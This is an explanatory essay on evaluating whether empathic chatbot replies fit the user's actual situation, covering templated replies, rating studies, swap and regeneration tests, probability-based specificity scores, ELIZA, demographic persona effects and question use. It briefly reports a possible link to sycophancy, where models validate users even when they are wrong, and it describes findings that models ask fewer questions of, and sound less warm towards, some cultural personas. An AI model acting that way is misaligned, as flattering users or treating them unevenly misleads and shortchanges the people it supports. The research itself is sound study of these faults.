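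So far the template ranks the replies as the three tests would. But suppose Reply C ended by telling the user to book tonight's flight and ask for emergency leave, instead of asking about the prognosis. Its string would then be XPA, which the template covers completely, even though every part of the reply would still depend on the user's situation. Reply A would no longer fully match the template if it ended with "How are you feeling?", but it would be no more specific. A match shows what kinds of things a reply does but not how well it does them.

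Gueorguieva and colleagues stress that the models' replies aren't like an automated voicemail message, because the replies usually refer back to what the person said. They also say they mean "templated" as a description, not a criticism. A person might not notice the pattern in the first few replies but would after many.

They also argue that using one template across very different situations implies some insensitivity to context, almost by definition. A model that uses the same order of functions for a breakup and a problem at work isn't adapting that order to the situation, but it may still adapt the content. Similarly, a doctor may take every patient's history in the same order and still prescribe different drugs. The argument is strongest when a function itself is wrong for the situation. Validation is a poor choice for someone about to do something harmful, and advice may be a poor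 choice for someone who only wants to be heard. A model that validates in 90% of its replies must either encounter very few people for whom validation is wrong or validate some of them anyway. The researchers see a possible connection with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to affirm users even when they are mistaken.

Whether the content is specific is a matter for the specificity test.

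### Why do people rate these replies so highly?

In the first study, 500 online raters read replies next to the original posts and scored each reply for empathy from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written it. The freelancers' replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Length doesn't explain the gap, since Llama 3.1's replies scored higher than the freelancers' despite averaging 147 words to their 234.

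Other studies have had similar results. A review by Desmond Ong, who also worked on the template study, and three colleagues found that all 19 of the effects they collected favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average. The people AI outperformed in the reviewed studies included physicians, therapists and trained crisis responders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. A separate review of healthcare research found that AI did better in 13 of 15 studies.

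Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, had already made a similar comparison in which raters could see replies to the same post one after another. They had a research assistant with psychology training write a careful reply to each of 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. About 190 people rated these replies and others by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral, and consistently found the models' replies more empathic. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which a classifier rated models' replies to posts on a mental health forum as more empathic than human ones.

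Lee and colleagues had already noticed during pilot work with about 20 models that all the replies followed a similar template, which, according to a footnote in the same paper, made it hard to see differences in empathy between models. In one of their published examples, a user wanted to comfort a colleague after a breakup. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral all began by restating the situation and approving of the user's wish to help. But the research assistant also began by calling the user thoughtful and kind, so this opening isn't unique to machines.

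Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template helps to explain the high ratings, because models may have learned a set of behaviours that people like. This is plausible, since paraphrasing and validation show some understanding, and advice shows an effort to help. But model replies also differ from human ones in many other ways, including grammar and polish, so the ratings don't show whether the template contributes. A better test would compare the ratings of the roughly 117 freelancer replies that matched the template with those of the 173 that didn't. The Reddit comments provide a little evidence that people also like replies that don't follow the template, since they were the most upvoted long comments under their posts and just 6% followed it. But voters had no model replies to choose from, and people upvote comments for many reasons besides empathy.

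Replies can follow a common template and still be rated highly. Each rater in the template study judged between four and eight replies, from a mix of writers, and scored each one separately. Someone who uses the same chatbot every week gets many more replies, all from one writer. None of the raters had written the posts, so their scores are onlookers' judgements of perceived empathy.

The advantage also varies with the situation and with what people believe about the writer. In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*, psychologists at Manchester and Durham describe an experiment in which 390 people imagined feeling angry, afraid or sad and then read a supportive message. They rated AI messages as more supportive for anger and fear, with no reliable difference for sadness. The psychologists also describe nine other studies, with 6,282 participants, in which people rated identical AI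 replies as more empathic when they thought a person had written them. Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026) reports that people who rated AI's empathic responses above human ones still tended to choose a human when asked whom they wanted empathy from. Ratings of the text seem to leave out part of what people want, which may be another person's time and effort rather than specificity.

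### Repetition within a conversation

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, looked for the same tactics in longer exchanges. They compared 322 emotional-support conversations between people and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 with 50 conversations between people. A model that used a tactic in one turn had a 50% to 56% chance of using it again in the next, compared with 27% for human supporters.

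Part of this difference comes from length. The human turns averaged 21 words and contained about two of the ten tactics. A supporter who picks two tactics at random each turn will repeat a given one 20% of the time. With 4.5 tactics per turn, about what two small Qwen models produced in another part of the study, the figure rises to 45%. Zhan and colleagues address this by also measuring how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn hadn't included it. The previous turn made a large difference for the models but little for people, which is better evidence of repetition than the doubled rate.

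The models asked questions in 25% to 34% of turns, compared with 42% for the human supporters. The models' rates are well above those for single replies, even though these models are older, so the one-reply format may have reduced the number of questions. The models gave advice far more often than they asked questions, in 64% to 89% of turns.

Repetition may put users off, but the evidence is weak. In 69 conversations from Suh and colleagues' data, people whose chatbot repeated its tactics more were less willing to use it again (a correlation of −0.29). That was the only significant result among eight correlations, and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The other three measures of satisfaction also fell as repetition rose, but by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

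*HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model replies at the same points in emotional-support conversations, using raters who didn't know which were which. People remained better at reframing problems to fit the conversation, naming tension, and shifting tone subtly. Their advantage was clearest when the person seeking support was adversarial.

### What clinicians found

Clinicians who read whole conversations have criticised the content of the advice as well as its form. Deccan Herald's *AI Chatbots as therapists* describes a Brown University study in which seven counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy held self-counselling sessions with models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, that the researchers had prompted to act as cognitive behavioural therapists. Three licensed clinical psychologists then reviewed a selection of conversations, either simulated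 or based on real life, for breaches of professional ethics. They identified five kinds of problem, one of which was that the models took too little account of a person's past experiences and gave generic advice.

The psychologists were considering whether the advice suited the person, which is closer to judging specificity than anything in the template study. But they were looking for faults, and the news report doesn't say how often this one occurred or whether human therapists reviewed in the same way would have done better. A more recent report, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), describes research with a similar result, in which chatbots showed remarkable empathy in live sessions but didn't consistently adapt the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy to the individual user.

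## Would the reply change if the user's situation changed?

Comparing strings of tactics, as Gueorguieva and colleagues did, can't show whether a reply's content is specific to the user's situation. That requires comparing situations, and there are two ways to do it. The swap test keeps the reply, changes the situation, and checks whether the reply still fits. The regeneration test changes the situation, has the model reply again, and compares the two replies.

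### How to run the two tests

The swap test can take the form of a guessing game:

1. Take a user's message and the reply to it.
2. Add other messages of similar length and detail, so that there are k in total.
3. Shuffle them and show them to a judge together with the reply.
4. Ask the judge which message the reply answers.
5. Repeat this for many replies and compare the share of correct answers with 1/k, the share expected from guessing.

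With four messages, a judge who guesses will be right 25% of the time. If a reply fits the true message and one other equally well, the judge has to guess between them, and the expected score is 50%. The score reflects how many of the alternatives a reply rules out. One correct answer means little, since a judge could get it by luck. But if judges are right about 70 replies out of 100, they have covered 45 of the 75 percentage points between guessing and a perfect score, or 60%.

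The regeneration test goes like this:

1. Have the model reply to the original message at least twice.
2. Change one detail of the message and have the model reply to the new version.
3. Measure the difference between replies to the two versions.
4. Subtract the difference between two replies to the same version.

The last step is necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies to an identical message will differ anyway. Suppose replies to the two versions differ by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). If two replies to the same version differ by 0.30, the change in the situation accounts for only 0.05 of the difference. If two replies to the same version differ by 0.10, the change accounts for 0.25.

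The swap test can be used on a single reply, including an old one written by a person. The regeneration test is for evaluating models, because it requires being able to request another reply. Its result also depends on how the difference between replies is measured. Counting shared words will pick up every change of phrasing, while comparing sequences of tactics will miss a complete change of subject. Listing the inferences, questions and recommendations in each reply would take longer but would better capture the differences that matter.

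If the hospice message in a regeneration test mentioned the nine years of silence, the writer of Reply A would offer the same condolences. The writer of Reply B would add only a clause about the silence, repeating what the user had said. The writer of Reply C would ask a new question, perhaps whether the user wants to see their father at all.

### A score based on probabilities

A judge's answer is only right or wrong. Probabilities allow a finer score, because a language model can calculate how probable any given text is after a given message, by multiplying the probabilities of its words one after another. Let x be the user's message, y the reply, and x′ any of the other messages. The score is then

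log p(y | x) − log (average of p(y | x′) over the other messages).

A score of zero means the reply is no more probable after this message than after the others. With base-2 logarithms, each additional point doubles the reply's probability after this message relative to its probability after the others.

The subtraction removes whatever makes a reply likely in every situation. Earlier, a grader's score was split into a(y), which depends on the reply alone, and b(x, y), which depends on how well the reply fits the message. If the log-probability has the same form, a(y) appears in both terms and cancels. A gentle tone or a polite ending then increases the difference only if it is more likely in this situation than in others.

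The score also predicts the result of a swap test. If the reply is R times as probable after the true message as after the average alternative, a judge who relies only on these probabilities will give the true message a probability of R / (R + k − 1). When R is 1, this equals 1/k.

The measure comes from work on bland replies in conversation programs. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) observed that the programs of the time tended to answer almost any message with safe remarks such as "I don't know". The programs looked for the most probable reply to each message. This favours remarks that are fairly likely after every message over specific answers, which are individually unlikely because there are so many possible ones. Li and colleagues proposed choosing replies by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing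 the message helps predict the reply, and vice versa. For a message S and a reply T, it is log p(T | S) − log p(T). Since p(T) is the reply's probability averaged over all the messages people might send, this is the score above with every possible message as an alternative.

A later paper, *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), sets out the two forms of the objective that follow from this idea. Leaving out a term for the length of the reply, they are

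log p(Y | X) − λ log p(Y), and

(1 − λ) log p(Y | X) + λ log p(X | Y).

Here X is the message, Y the reply and λ a weight. By Bayes' theorem, the two forms differ only by a term that is the same for all replies to a given message. The second form contains p(X | Y), the probability of the message given the reply, which a judge in the swap test has to estimate. The two tests therefore have a common basis.

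The weight λ is there because a reply can be specific and still badly written. The string "Hospice Monday sister leave" is very unlikely after any message, but it is far less likely after a message about a burglary, so it would score highly for specificity. Li and colleagues recognised that penalising common language can produce ungrammatical replies. A λ below 1 keeps some preference for things people would actually say. Choosing by mutual information also requires a varied list of candidate replies, because if they are all dull, the chosen reply will be too.

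Li and colleagues had people compare the resulting replies, but told them to prefer the more specific one. Their preferences can therefore show that the method made replies more specific, but not that people would have preferred more specific replies without the instruction.

### Scoring the three hospice replies

The probabilities in this table are invented and given in units of one in a trillion. Real probabilities for whole replies are far smaller, but only the ratios within a row affect the result. The unrelated messages are about a divorce, a burglary and a redundancy. The estranged version is the hospice message with the nine years of silence added.

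| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the true message | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Average after three unrelated messages | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Score against unrelated messages (base 2) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Judge's probability for the true message (k = 4) | 25% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Probability after the estranged version | 8 | 48 | 4 |
| Score against the estranged version (base 2) | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
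| Judge's probability for the true message (k = 2) | 50% | 57% | 94% |

Replies B and C are both 1,024 times as probable in their own situation as in reply to unrelated messages (10 points), so a judge would almost never mistake either for a reply to one of those messages. Reply B falls to 0.4 points when the comparison is with the estranged version. It keeps that small advantage because a writer who summarises everything would probably have mentioned the silence. Reply C still has 4 points, since few writers who knew about the estrangement would assume that the job was the main obstacle.

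Reply B was the same in both comparisons, so a specificity score is meaningless unless one knows what the alternatives were. Anyone can get a high score by choosing unrelated alternatives. Other messages about dying parents would make a stricter test, because they share much of the vocabulary. The strictest test is a minimal pair, two situations that differ in one detail that should, or should not, alter the reply. The original and the estranged version are such a pair.

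Another precaution is to delete, before running the test, the parts of a reply that only repeat the user's message. Without its summary, Reply B would do no better than Reply A when tested with the divorce. Reply C would lose a few nouns but keep the conflict between two obligations and the question about time.

Probabilities measure how likely a writer is to say something, not whether it is a good thing to say. If the model used to calculate them doesn't account for the nine years of silence, it will assign Reply C the same probability in both versions, and the reply will score zero. A human judge who noticed the mismatch would score the reply more accurately. Automatic judges have to be tested separately to see whether they detect such changes.

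### Specificity by echo

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, an MIT program that held typed conversations by repeating the user's own words. It searched each sentence for a keyword and rearranged the words around it. Its main scripts imitated a Rogerian therapist, and its replies were close to the caricature that had shocked Rogers.

Weizenbaum explained the method with an imaginary foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am". To seem interested, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" A rule can do the same for any sentence of the form "I am BLAH", whatever BLAH means. For "It seems that you hate me", a template finds "you" and "me", keeps the word between them, and produces "What makes you think I hate you". If the program finds no keyword, it makes a contentless remark or returns to something the user said earlier.

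In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman says that her boyfriend made her come here, and the program repeats this with the pronouns changed. Much later she answers a question with "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The question reads like a therapist making a connection. A judge in a swap test could easily match it to the right conversation, unless users in the other conversations had also said that a boyfriend made them come.

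The program would also pass simple versions of the regeneration test. Changing "I am unhappy" to "I am dying" changes the reply to "How long have you been dying". The new reply depends on the user's words, but it is a terrible thing to say.

A minimal pair exposes an echo only if the change is in something the program would not repeat. Once ELIZA has found a keyword and reaches a comma or full stop, it deletes the rest of the message. Under its rule for "I am", a user who writes "I am unhappy, my father is dying" therefore gets the same reply as one who writes "I am unhappy, my team lost again". Language models read the whole message and can repeat all of it, so the change has to affect what the facts imply, as the estrangement does.

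### Which changes should matter?

A model that altered its reply whenever anything in the message changed would do very well on a careless regeneration test. But many details make no difference to what the user needs. These changes to the hospice message illustrate the range:

| Change to the message | What should happen to a reply like C |
|---|---|
| The father entered the hospice on Tuesday, not Monday | Nothing |
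| A brother, not a sister, wants the user to fly home | One word changes |
| The employer has offered unlimited leave | The conflict with the job disappears |
| The staff expect the father to die within days | The question goes, and advice about travelling tonight takes its place |
| The user and the father haven't spoken for nine years | Both the interpretation and the question change |

A fair test therefore needs both kinds of pair, with separate results for each. A model should change its reply a lot for the last three rows and hardly at all for the first two. A single average would not distinguish a model that does this from one that changes every reply a little.

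Someone has to decide which changes should affect the reply, and changes to facts about the user, rather than the events, are the hardest to judge. Should a reply about a quarrel with a brother depend on whether the user is 17 or 55, a man or a woman, from Seoul or Leeds? Age may matter a lot if the user still lives with the brother and their parents. In other cases, a reply that changes with the user's background may only repeat a stereotype.

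### Changing who the user is

In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) kept the experience constant and changed the person describing it. They paired each of 300 short accounts of emotional experiences from an international survey with each of 315 personas, giving 94,500 interactions. A persona could specify an age group (six options), a gender (four) and a cultural region (eight), or leave out any of these. They tested Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

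In each conversation, the user gave their age group, culture and gender in one line, asked "Who am I?" and then described the experience. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, which should leave little variation between replies to the same prompt. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 on each of EPITOME's three mechanisms and compared the scores with and without each attribute.

Culture had its largest effect on exploration. The table gives the average change in the exploration score when the researchers added a culture to personas that might also include an age and a gender.

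| Culture added | Llama 3 | GPT-4o Mini | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | +0.18 | +0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Protestant Europe | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| African-Islamic | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Confucian | −0.51 | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

The forum replies that Sharma and colleagues labelled by hand averaged 0.39 for exploration, so a drop of 0.4 or 0.5 is large. Adding a gender changed the score by less than 0.1 in every case. Interpretation scores for the Confucian personas hardly moved, but emotional reactions fell by 0.46 with DeepSeek and 0.36 with Gemini. When people described the same experience but said they came from a Confucian culture, they got replies with less exploration, and the replies from DeepSeek and Gemini were also noticeably less warm.

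The researchers also measured how much naming a culture changed the replies, relative to how much the replies varied among themselves. A ratio above 1 means, roughly, that naming the culture changed the replies more than moving from one experience to another did. For Confucian personas, the ratio was above 1 with all four models, from 1.02 with GPT-4o Mini to 1.59 with Llama. For English-speaking personas, it was between 0.57 and 0.82. The words most typical of Llama's replies included "filial" and "piety" for Confucian personas, "grog" for English-speaking personas, and "mate" and "dude" for men.

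A judge could easily match these replies to the right personas, so they would pass a swap test on culture. But they are specific only to a category of people. The word "piety", for example, doesn't refer to anything that happened to this user. A test of responsiveness should hold the category constant and vary what happened to the user.

The set-up probably exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with three demographic labels. The prompt also told the models to base the reply on the user's description and identity, so following it meant taking the user's culture into account. The drop in exploration is more informative than the fact that the replies changed, because nothing in the prompt told the models to explore less.

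Malik and colleagues leave open whether a model should give everyone the same empathic response or adapt it to the person. Asking fewer questions might be defensible because some people find direct questions about feelings intrusive, but that defense would need evidence from the people concerned, which the scores can't provide. Without that evidence, a drop of 0.4 or more in exploration looks unjustified.

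### Same words, different contexts

*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the opposite, keeping the user's words and changing the circumstances. The benchmark tests models that take speech as input, and each item pairs a spoken remark with a short written context. For example, "Then just give him some money" might be about a relative in difficulty or a political candidate. A model that only repeats the remark will give the same answer to both, so echoing the user helps less, though a model can still echo details from the written context.

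The benchmark has 1,885 items. The researchers paired each of 281 clips from a television series with three different contexts, and each of 303 clips from podcasts and online videos with two. The remaining 436 items reverse the design, pairing each of 109 contexts with remarks spoken in four tones of voice. A language model wrote the contexts. Human checkers found about 70% of them coherent and revised the rest.

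A score called discrimination, from 1 to 6, measures how much a model's replies vary across contexts or tones. A 1 means identical content and a 4 means mostly different replies. A 5 means clear differences in highly standardised ("template-like") wording, and a 6 means varied wording that suits each context. GPT-5 mini assigned the scores, with manual checks. A separate score for naturalness runs from 1 to 4.

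| Model | Context changed (television) | Context changed (podcasts and videos) | Only tone changed | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (audio) | 4.85 | 4.38 | 2.17 | 3.95 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.14 | 5.02 | 2.77 | 3.77 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 5.15 | 4.95 | 3.08 | 3.88 |
| Qwen-Audio | 4.78 | 5.01 | 4.63 | 2.37 |
| Flamingo | 4.10 | 3.79 | 2.66 | 2.27 |

All nine models in the study averaged between 3.8 and 5.2 when the written context changed. They clearly adapted their content to it, and the best of them scored around the level labelled template-like on the scale. The researchers' example from GPT-4o fits this description, since its replies to different contexts all analysed the situation, made suggestions and ended with a question. This is consistent with the idea that a model can change the content of its replies while keeping the same order of functions.

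The scores were much lower when only the tone of voice changed, between 2.2 and 3.1 for every model except Qwen-Audio. A score of 2 means the replies had the same core content with small changes of wording. Yet tone can matter as much as context. Someone who says angrily that you sometimes need to quarrel to solve problems may want support, while someone who says it calmly may only be stating a view. The scores may be lower because a change of tone gives the models no new words to repeat, or because the models are poor at recognizing emotion in speech. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a model that adapts its reply to one kind of change won't necessarily adapt it to another.

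Qwen-Audio had the highest discrimination score overall and one of the lowest for naturalness. According to Luo and colleagues, its output varied mainly because it analysed the recordings instead of replying to the speaker. An accurate description of an angry voice changes when the voice does. As with the demographic personas, a high score for variation showed only that the model had detected a difference.

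The scores also somewhat overstate how much replies change with the situation. The contexts for each remark usually differ widely, as with the relative and the candidate, so they are more like unrelated situations than like the estranged father example. There is also no baseline comparing two replies to the same context, so random variation could raise a score. An average near 5 could come from replies that are all template-like or from a mixture of 4s and 6s.

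### Why not ask the user?

People are bad at noticing when a description of them would fit everybody else too. So even though users know more about their situation than any judge, asking them whether a reply fits it doesn't reliably show that the reply is specific to them.

In a classroom experiment, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description, which each believed to be their own. It was made up of vague statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated its accuracy at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly's review of later research, reports that nobody gave a rating below 2 and only five students gave one below 4. The tendency to accept vague descriptions as accurate accounts of oneself became known as the Forer effect or the Barnum effect.

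The statements did apply to the students, so the students weren't exactly wrong. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, pointed out that a description can have "universal validity", meaning it is true of everyone. He compared this to having two eyes, which doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another because all vertebrates have them. The students could check the description against themselves, but they had no other descriptions or people to compare it with.

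Reply A has the same advantage. "It sounds incredibly hard, and whatever you're feeling right now is okay" is true for nearly everyone who writes to a chatbot in distress. Its warmth probably helps too. According to DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes*, people tend to prefer positive and personal statements about themselves. Weizenbaum noticed something similar with ELIZA. If a psychiatrist responds to a story about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there must be a reason for asking and credits the psychiatrist with an understanding that the patient supplied.

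Forer's result comes from personality descriptions, so it is uncertain how strongly it applies to supportive replies. Some users do notice when an answer is general, as the employee who had written about a conflict with a friend did. A user's rating is still good evidence of perceived empathy, but only weak evidence that the reply is specific.

Users can still be useful judges if they have something to compare. One could show a user several replies, one written for them and the others for people with similar problems, and ask which was theirs. This reverses the swap test by matching one situation against k replies, and chance is again 1/k. In choosing, the user can draw on facts they left out of their message. If a reply is rated 5 out of 5 for fit but its recipient can't pick it out of a set of four, it would be like Forer's horoscope, which seemed personal but could apply to almost anyone.

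### When a general reply is the right one

"I'm so sorry about your father" would suit almost anyone whose father had just died, so its specificity score against other bereavements is close to zero, and it would hardly change in a regeneration test. It is also the right thing to say, and counting it as a fault would push writers towards elaborate condolences that many grieving people would find strange or tiresome.

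One solution is to apply the tests to the whole reply rather than to each sentence. Reply C begins with "I'm sorry about your father", which does not weaken the interpretation and question that follow. A grader could check whether at least one important part of the reply depends on the situation, and give no extra credit beyond that. This threshold would also discourage writers from adding details just to raise the score, for example by lengthening Reply B's summary. The weight λ serves a similar purpose in dialogue generation, because it still gives some credit to remarks that are simply likely and appropriate.

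Some messages contain very little detail for a reply to address. If a user writes only "My dad died this morning", a reply that mentions a conflict between family and work has invented that conflict. Most people would offer condolences and perhaps ask a gentle question, whoever wrote those words. The reply is general because the message is, so a low score would be unfair. An evaluator could compare the bereavement with a different kind of event, such as a father's retirement, and require only that the reply recognise the death. If the user then adds that they hadn't spoken to him in nine years, the evaluator can expect the next reply to be more specific.

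## Does the reply ask anything, and should it?

A message as short as "My dad died this morning" contains few details for a reply to address, and the simplest way to learn more is to ask. But people also ask questions to show concern, to give advice politely, or to keep a conversation going when they have nothing else to say, so a test of exploration has to distinguish between these uses.

### What questions do

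*A Taxonomy of Empathetic Questions in Social Dialogs* (Svikhnushina, Voinea and colleagues, 2022) classifies the questions that listeners asked in EmpatheticDialogues, the crowdworker conversations from which Welivita and Pu drew their list of intents. Listeners asked at least one question in 61% of the dataset's 24,850 short conversations.

Each question in this scheme has two labels, an act and an intent. The act is what the question does with the facts, such as requesting information or suggesting a cause. The intent is the effect the listener seems to want on the speaker's emotions. If someone describes a daughter's success and the listener asks "How old is she?", the act is a request for information and the intent is to amplify the speaker's pride. The shares below come from 5,272 hand-labelled questions.

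| Act | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 51.9% | "What are you studying?" |
| Ask about a consequence | 19.3% | "Did they steal a lot?" |
| Ask about a cause | 10.8% | "What happened?" |
| Suggest a solution | 5.9% | "Did you try redoing your steps of the last day?" |
| Ask for confirmation | 5.6% | "Oh did you?" |
| Suggest a reason | 3.8% | "Were you in a bad part of town or anything?" |
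| Rhetorical question or irony | 2.8% | "Wow, how amazing is that!?" |

Of the 12 intents, expressing interest is the most common (55%), followed by expressing concern (20%) and sympathizing (7%). The rest include offering relief, calming someone down and passing judgement. The shares are approximate because the labellers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss's kappa, was 0.34 for acts and 0.27 for intents. The researchers kept a label when at least two of three labellers chose it.

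The scheme fixes one problem with EPITOME. Sharma and colleagues marked "Have you considered trying meditation?" as a strong exploration, but this scheme would count it as suggesting a solution. Questions that suggest a solution made up 4.7% of the questions in listeners' first replies and 9.3% in their second, so people seem to hold back this kind of advice until they have heard a little more.

But the scheme doesn't distinguish between the questions in Replies B and C. The researchers label "Are you okay?", asked after a breakup, as a request for information that expresses concern. "How are you holding up?" and the question about what the hospice staff have said would presumably get the same two labels. Sorting questions by what the answer would settle is more useful for the exploration test.

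| Purpose of the question | Example for the hospice message | What the answer would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Seek a missing fact | "Have the hospice staff said whether he is likely to have days or months?" | Whether to travel tonight |
| Check an interpretation | "Is the job the main thing keeping you from going?" | Whether to discuss leave or the father |
| Offer to talk | "Do you want to talk about it?" | Whether to continue |
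| Keep the conversation going | "How are you holding up?" | Nothing in particular |

Questions that check an interpretation appear to be rare. In the taxonomy, asking for confirmation and suggesting a reason come closest, and together they account for 9.4% of questions. Even this figure is too high, because it includes questions like "Oh did you?", which don't check anything. *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* reports a similar imbalance for SimSimi, a commercial chatbot. Among its 3,108 replies related to depression, 21.8% were open-ended questions, such as "Why are you sad? Talk to me", and 2.0% were clarification questions. A grader that counted questions would score SimSimi well, even though it rarely checked its understanding.

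Svikhnushina and colleagues also found that when a speaker's first message was negative, the message after the listener's question was no longer negative in almost half of cases. They take this as a sign that the questions worked, but they didn't compare these conversations with ones in which the listener asked nothing, and people may calm down anyway as they talk. A change to a neutral label also doesn't always mean that the speaker feels better. In one of their examples, a speaker complains that their cat vomited on their shoes, and the listener asks if the cat is ill. The speaker answers that the cat just ate too much, which counts as neutral, but the speaker may still be upset, because a factual question tends to get a factual answer.

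### Would different answers lead to different next replies?

One practical check on a question looks at what would happen after the user answered it:

1. Write down two or three answers the user might plausibly give.
2. Write the best next reply to each answer.
3. Remove the parts of those replies that only acknowledge or repeat the answer.
4. Compare what is left.

If the remaining advice, inferences and further questions would be the same whatever the user answered, the supporter didn't need to ask. This is the regeneration test applied one turn later, with the user's answer as the detail that changes.

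Reply A has no question, so there is nothing to check. Reply C passes easily, because the advice about travel and leave depends on whether the answer is "days" or "months". It would also pass in the version where the user and the father haven't spoken for nine years, because deciding whether to see him is more urgent if he has days to live. Its question would no longer be the best one, though, and the check wouldn't show this, because it only tests whether an answer would be useful.

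Reply B is harder to judge because the check is too lenient for open questions like "How are you holding up?" One user might answer that they haven't slept since Monday, and another that they are fine but worried about money. Those answers call for different next replies, so the question seems to pass, but so would "Tell me more" or any other prompt that gets people talking. To make the check strict enough, the supporter should have to name the likely answers in advance and say what each would change. The writer of Reply C could do that, but the writer of Reply B could only say that the next reply depends on what the user brings up. Reply B's question is a reasonable way to start a conversation, but it doesn't show much understanding of this user's situation.

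A small calculation shows when asking a question is worthwhile. Suppose the user will follow whatever advice they get, and each outcome has an invented value from 0 to 10.

| | Father has days | Father has months | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise travelling tonight | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Advise negotiating leave first | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Ask, then give the better advice | 10 | 8 | 9 |

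Without asking, the best choice is to advise travelling tonight, which is worth 7 on average. Asking first is worth 9, a gain of 2 points that decision theorists call the value of information. If the sender had also mentioned that staff were calling relatives in, "days" would be 95% likely. Advising travel would then be worth 9.7 and asking first 9.9, a gain of only 0.2, which probably wouldn't justify making someone in distress write another message.

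The supporter could also advise the user to go tonight if the staff expect the father to live for days, and to talk to the employer first if they expect months. When there are only two possible answers, this may be better than asking, since the user doesn't have to write back. It works less well when there are many possible answers, or when reading them would be painful. Someone who hasn't yet considered that their father might die this week may not want to come across that possibility in a list of options.

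### Fewer likes, more replies

Sharma and colleagues used their trained classifier to study how people on TalkLife responded to different kinds of support. In general, replies with strong empathy received 45% more likes from the original poster than replies with none, and emotional reactions and interpretations were both well received. Replies with strong explorations, however, received 44% fewer likes but 47% more responses than replies with no exploration.

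If a batch of replies without exploration drew 100 likes and 100 further replies, a batch of the same size with strong exploration would draw 56 likes and 147 further replies. Replies with strong exploration would therefore rank far lower than the others if scored by likes, but far higher if scored by whether the conversation continued.

This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to ask or not to ask. Supporters may ask more often when a post is vague or worrying, and people who write such posts may use the like button less anyway. People who answer a question have already acknowledged it, so they have less reason to like it. Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifier sometimes mistook offers such as "Do you want to talk?" for explorations. An offer to talk is very likely to get a reply, so some of the 47% may come from such offers.

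A missing like doesn't mean that the person minded the question. Svikhnushina and colleagues cite 2017 research in which strangers got to know each other by online chat, and those who asked follow-up questions came across as more likable. People can warm to someone for asking a question without seeing anything to approve of in the question itself. "This must be terrifying" benefits the reader at once, but the benefit of "Are you feeling alone right now?" depends largely on how the supporter responds to the answer.

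Any score that records approval of one reply at a time has this weakness, including thumbs-up buttons and ratings by onlookers. It reflects the effort a question demands of the user, but not the better reply that the answer makes possible. Training on such a score could teach a model to stop asking questions. Counting how often users respond is also unreliable, because a closing question that leads nowhere counts as much as one that changes the advice. A better measure would cover both turns, for example by asking users to rate the exchange after they have answered the question and received the next reply.

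### Therapists and chatbots with the same script

Earlier studies of questioning rates mostly compared models with forum volunteers. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 licensed therapists with 3 to 49 years of experience. The researchers wrote two scenarios, each with five or six messages from a fictional user. In the first, a man is caught between his girlfriend and his parents, and the family's cultural background is left vague. In the second, someone describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal.

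The therapists saw one message at a time and typed a response to each. In May 2024, the same messages went to seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the companion apps Replika and Pi. Two researchers then coded all the responses using a standard list of therapeutic techniques. The table shows the average number of times a therapist or chatbot used each technique.

| Technique | Therapists | Chatbots |
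|---|---|---|
| Asking for elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirming something the person did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Naming the person's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Therapists asked for elaboration 2.2 times for every suggestion they made, while chatbots made 2.2 suggestions for every request for elaboration. The chatbots also wrote far more (1,415 words on average, compared with 393), so they asked for elaboration only about once every 416 words, compared with once every 60 for therapists. The differences in elaboration and suggestions remain statistically significant after correction for testing eight techniques, but those in teaching, affirming and reassuring do not. Chatbots named emotions as often as therapists did, so their weakness was in asking for elaboration.

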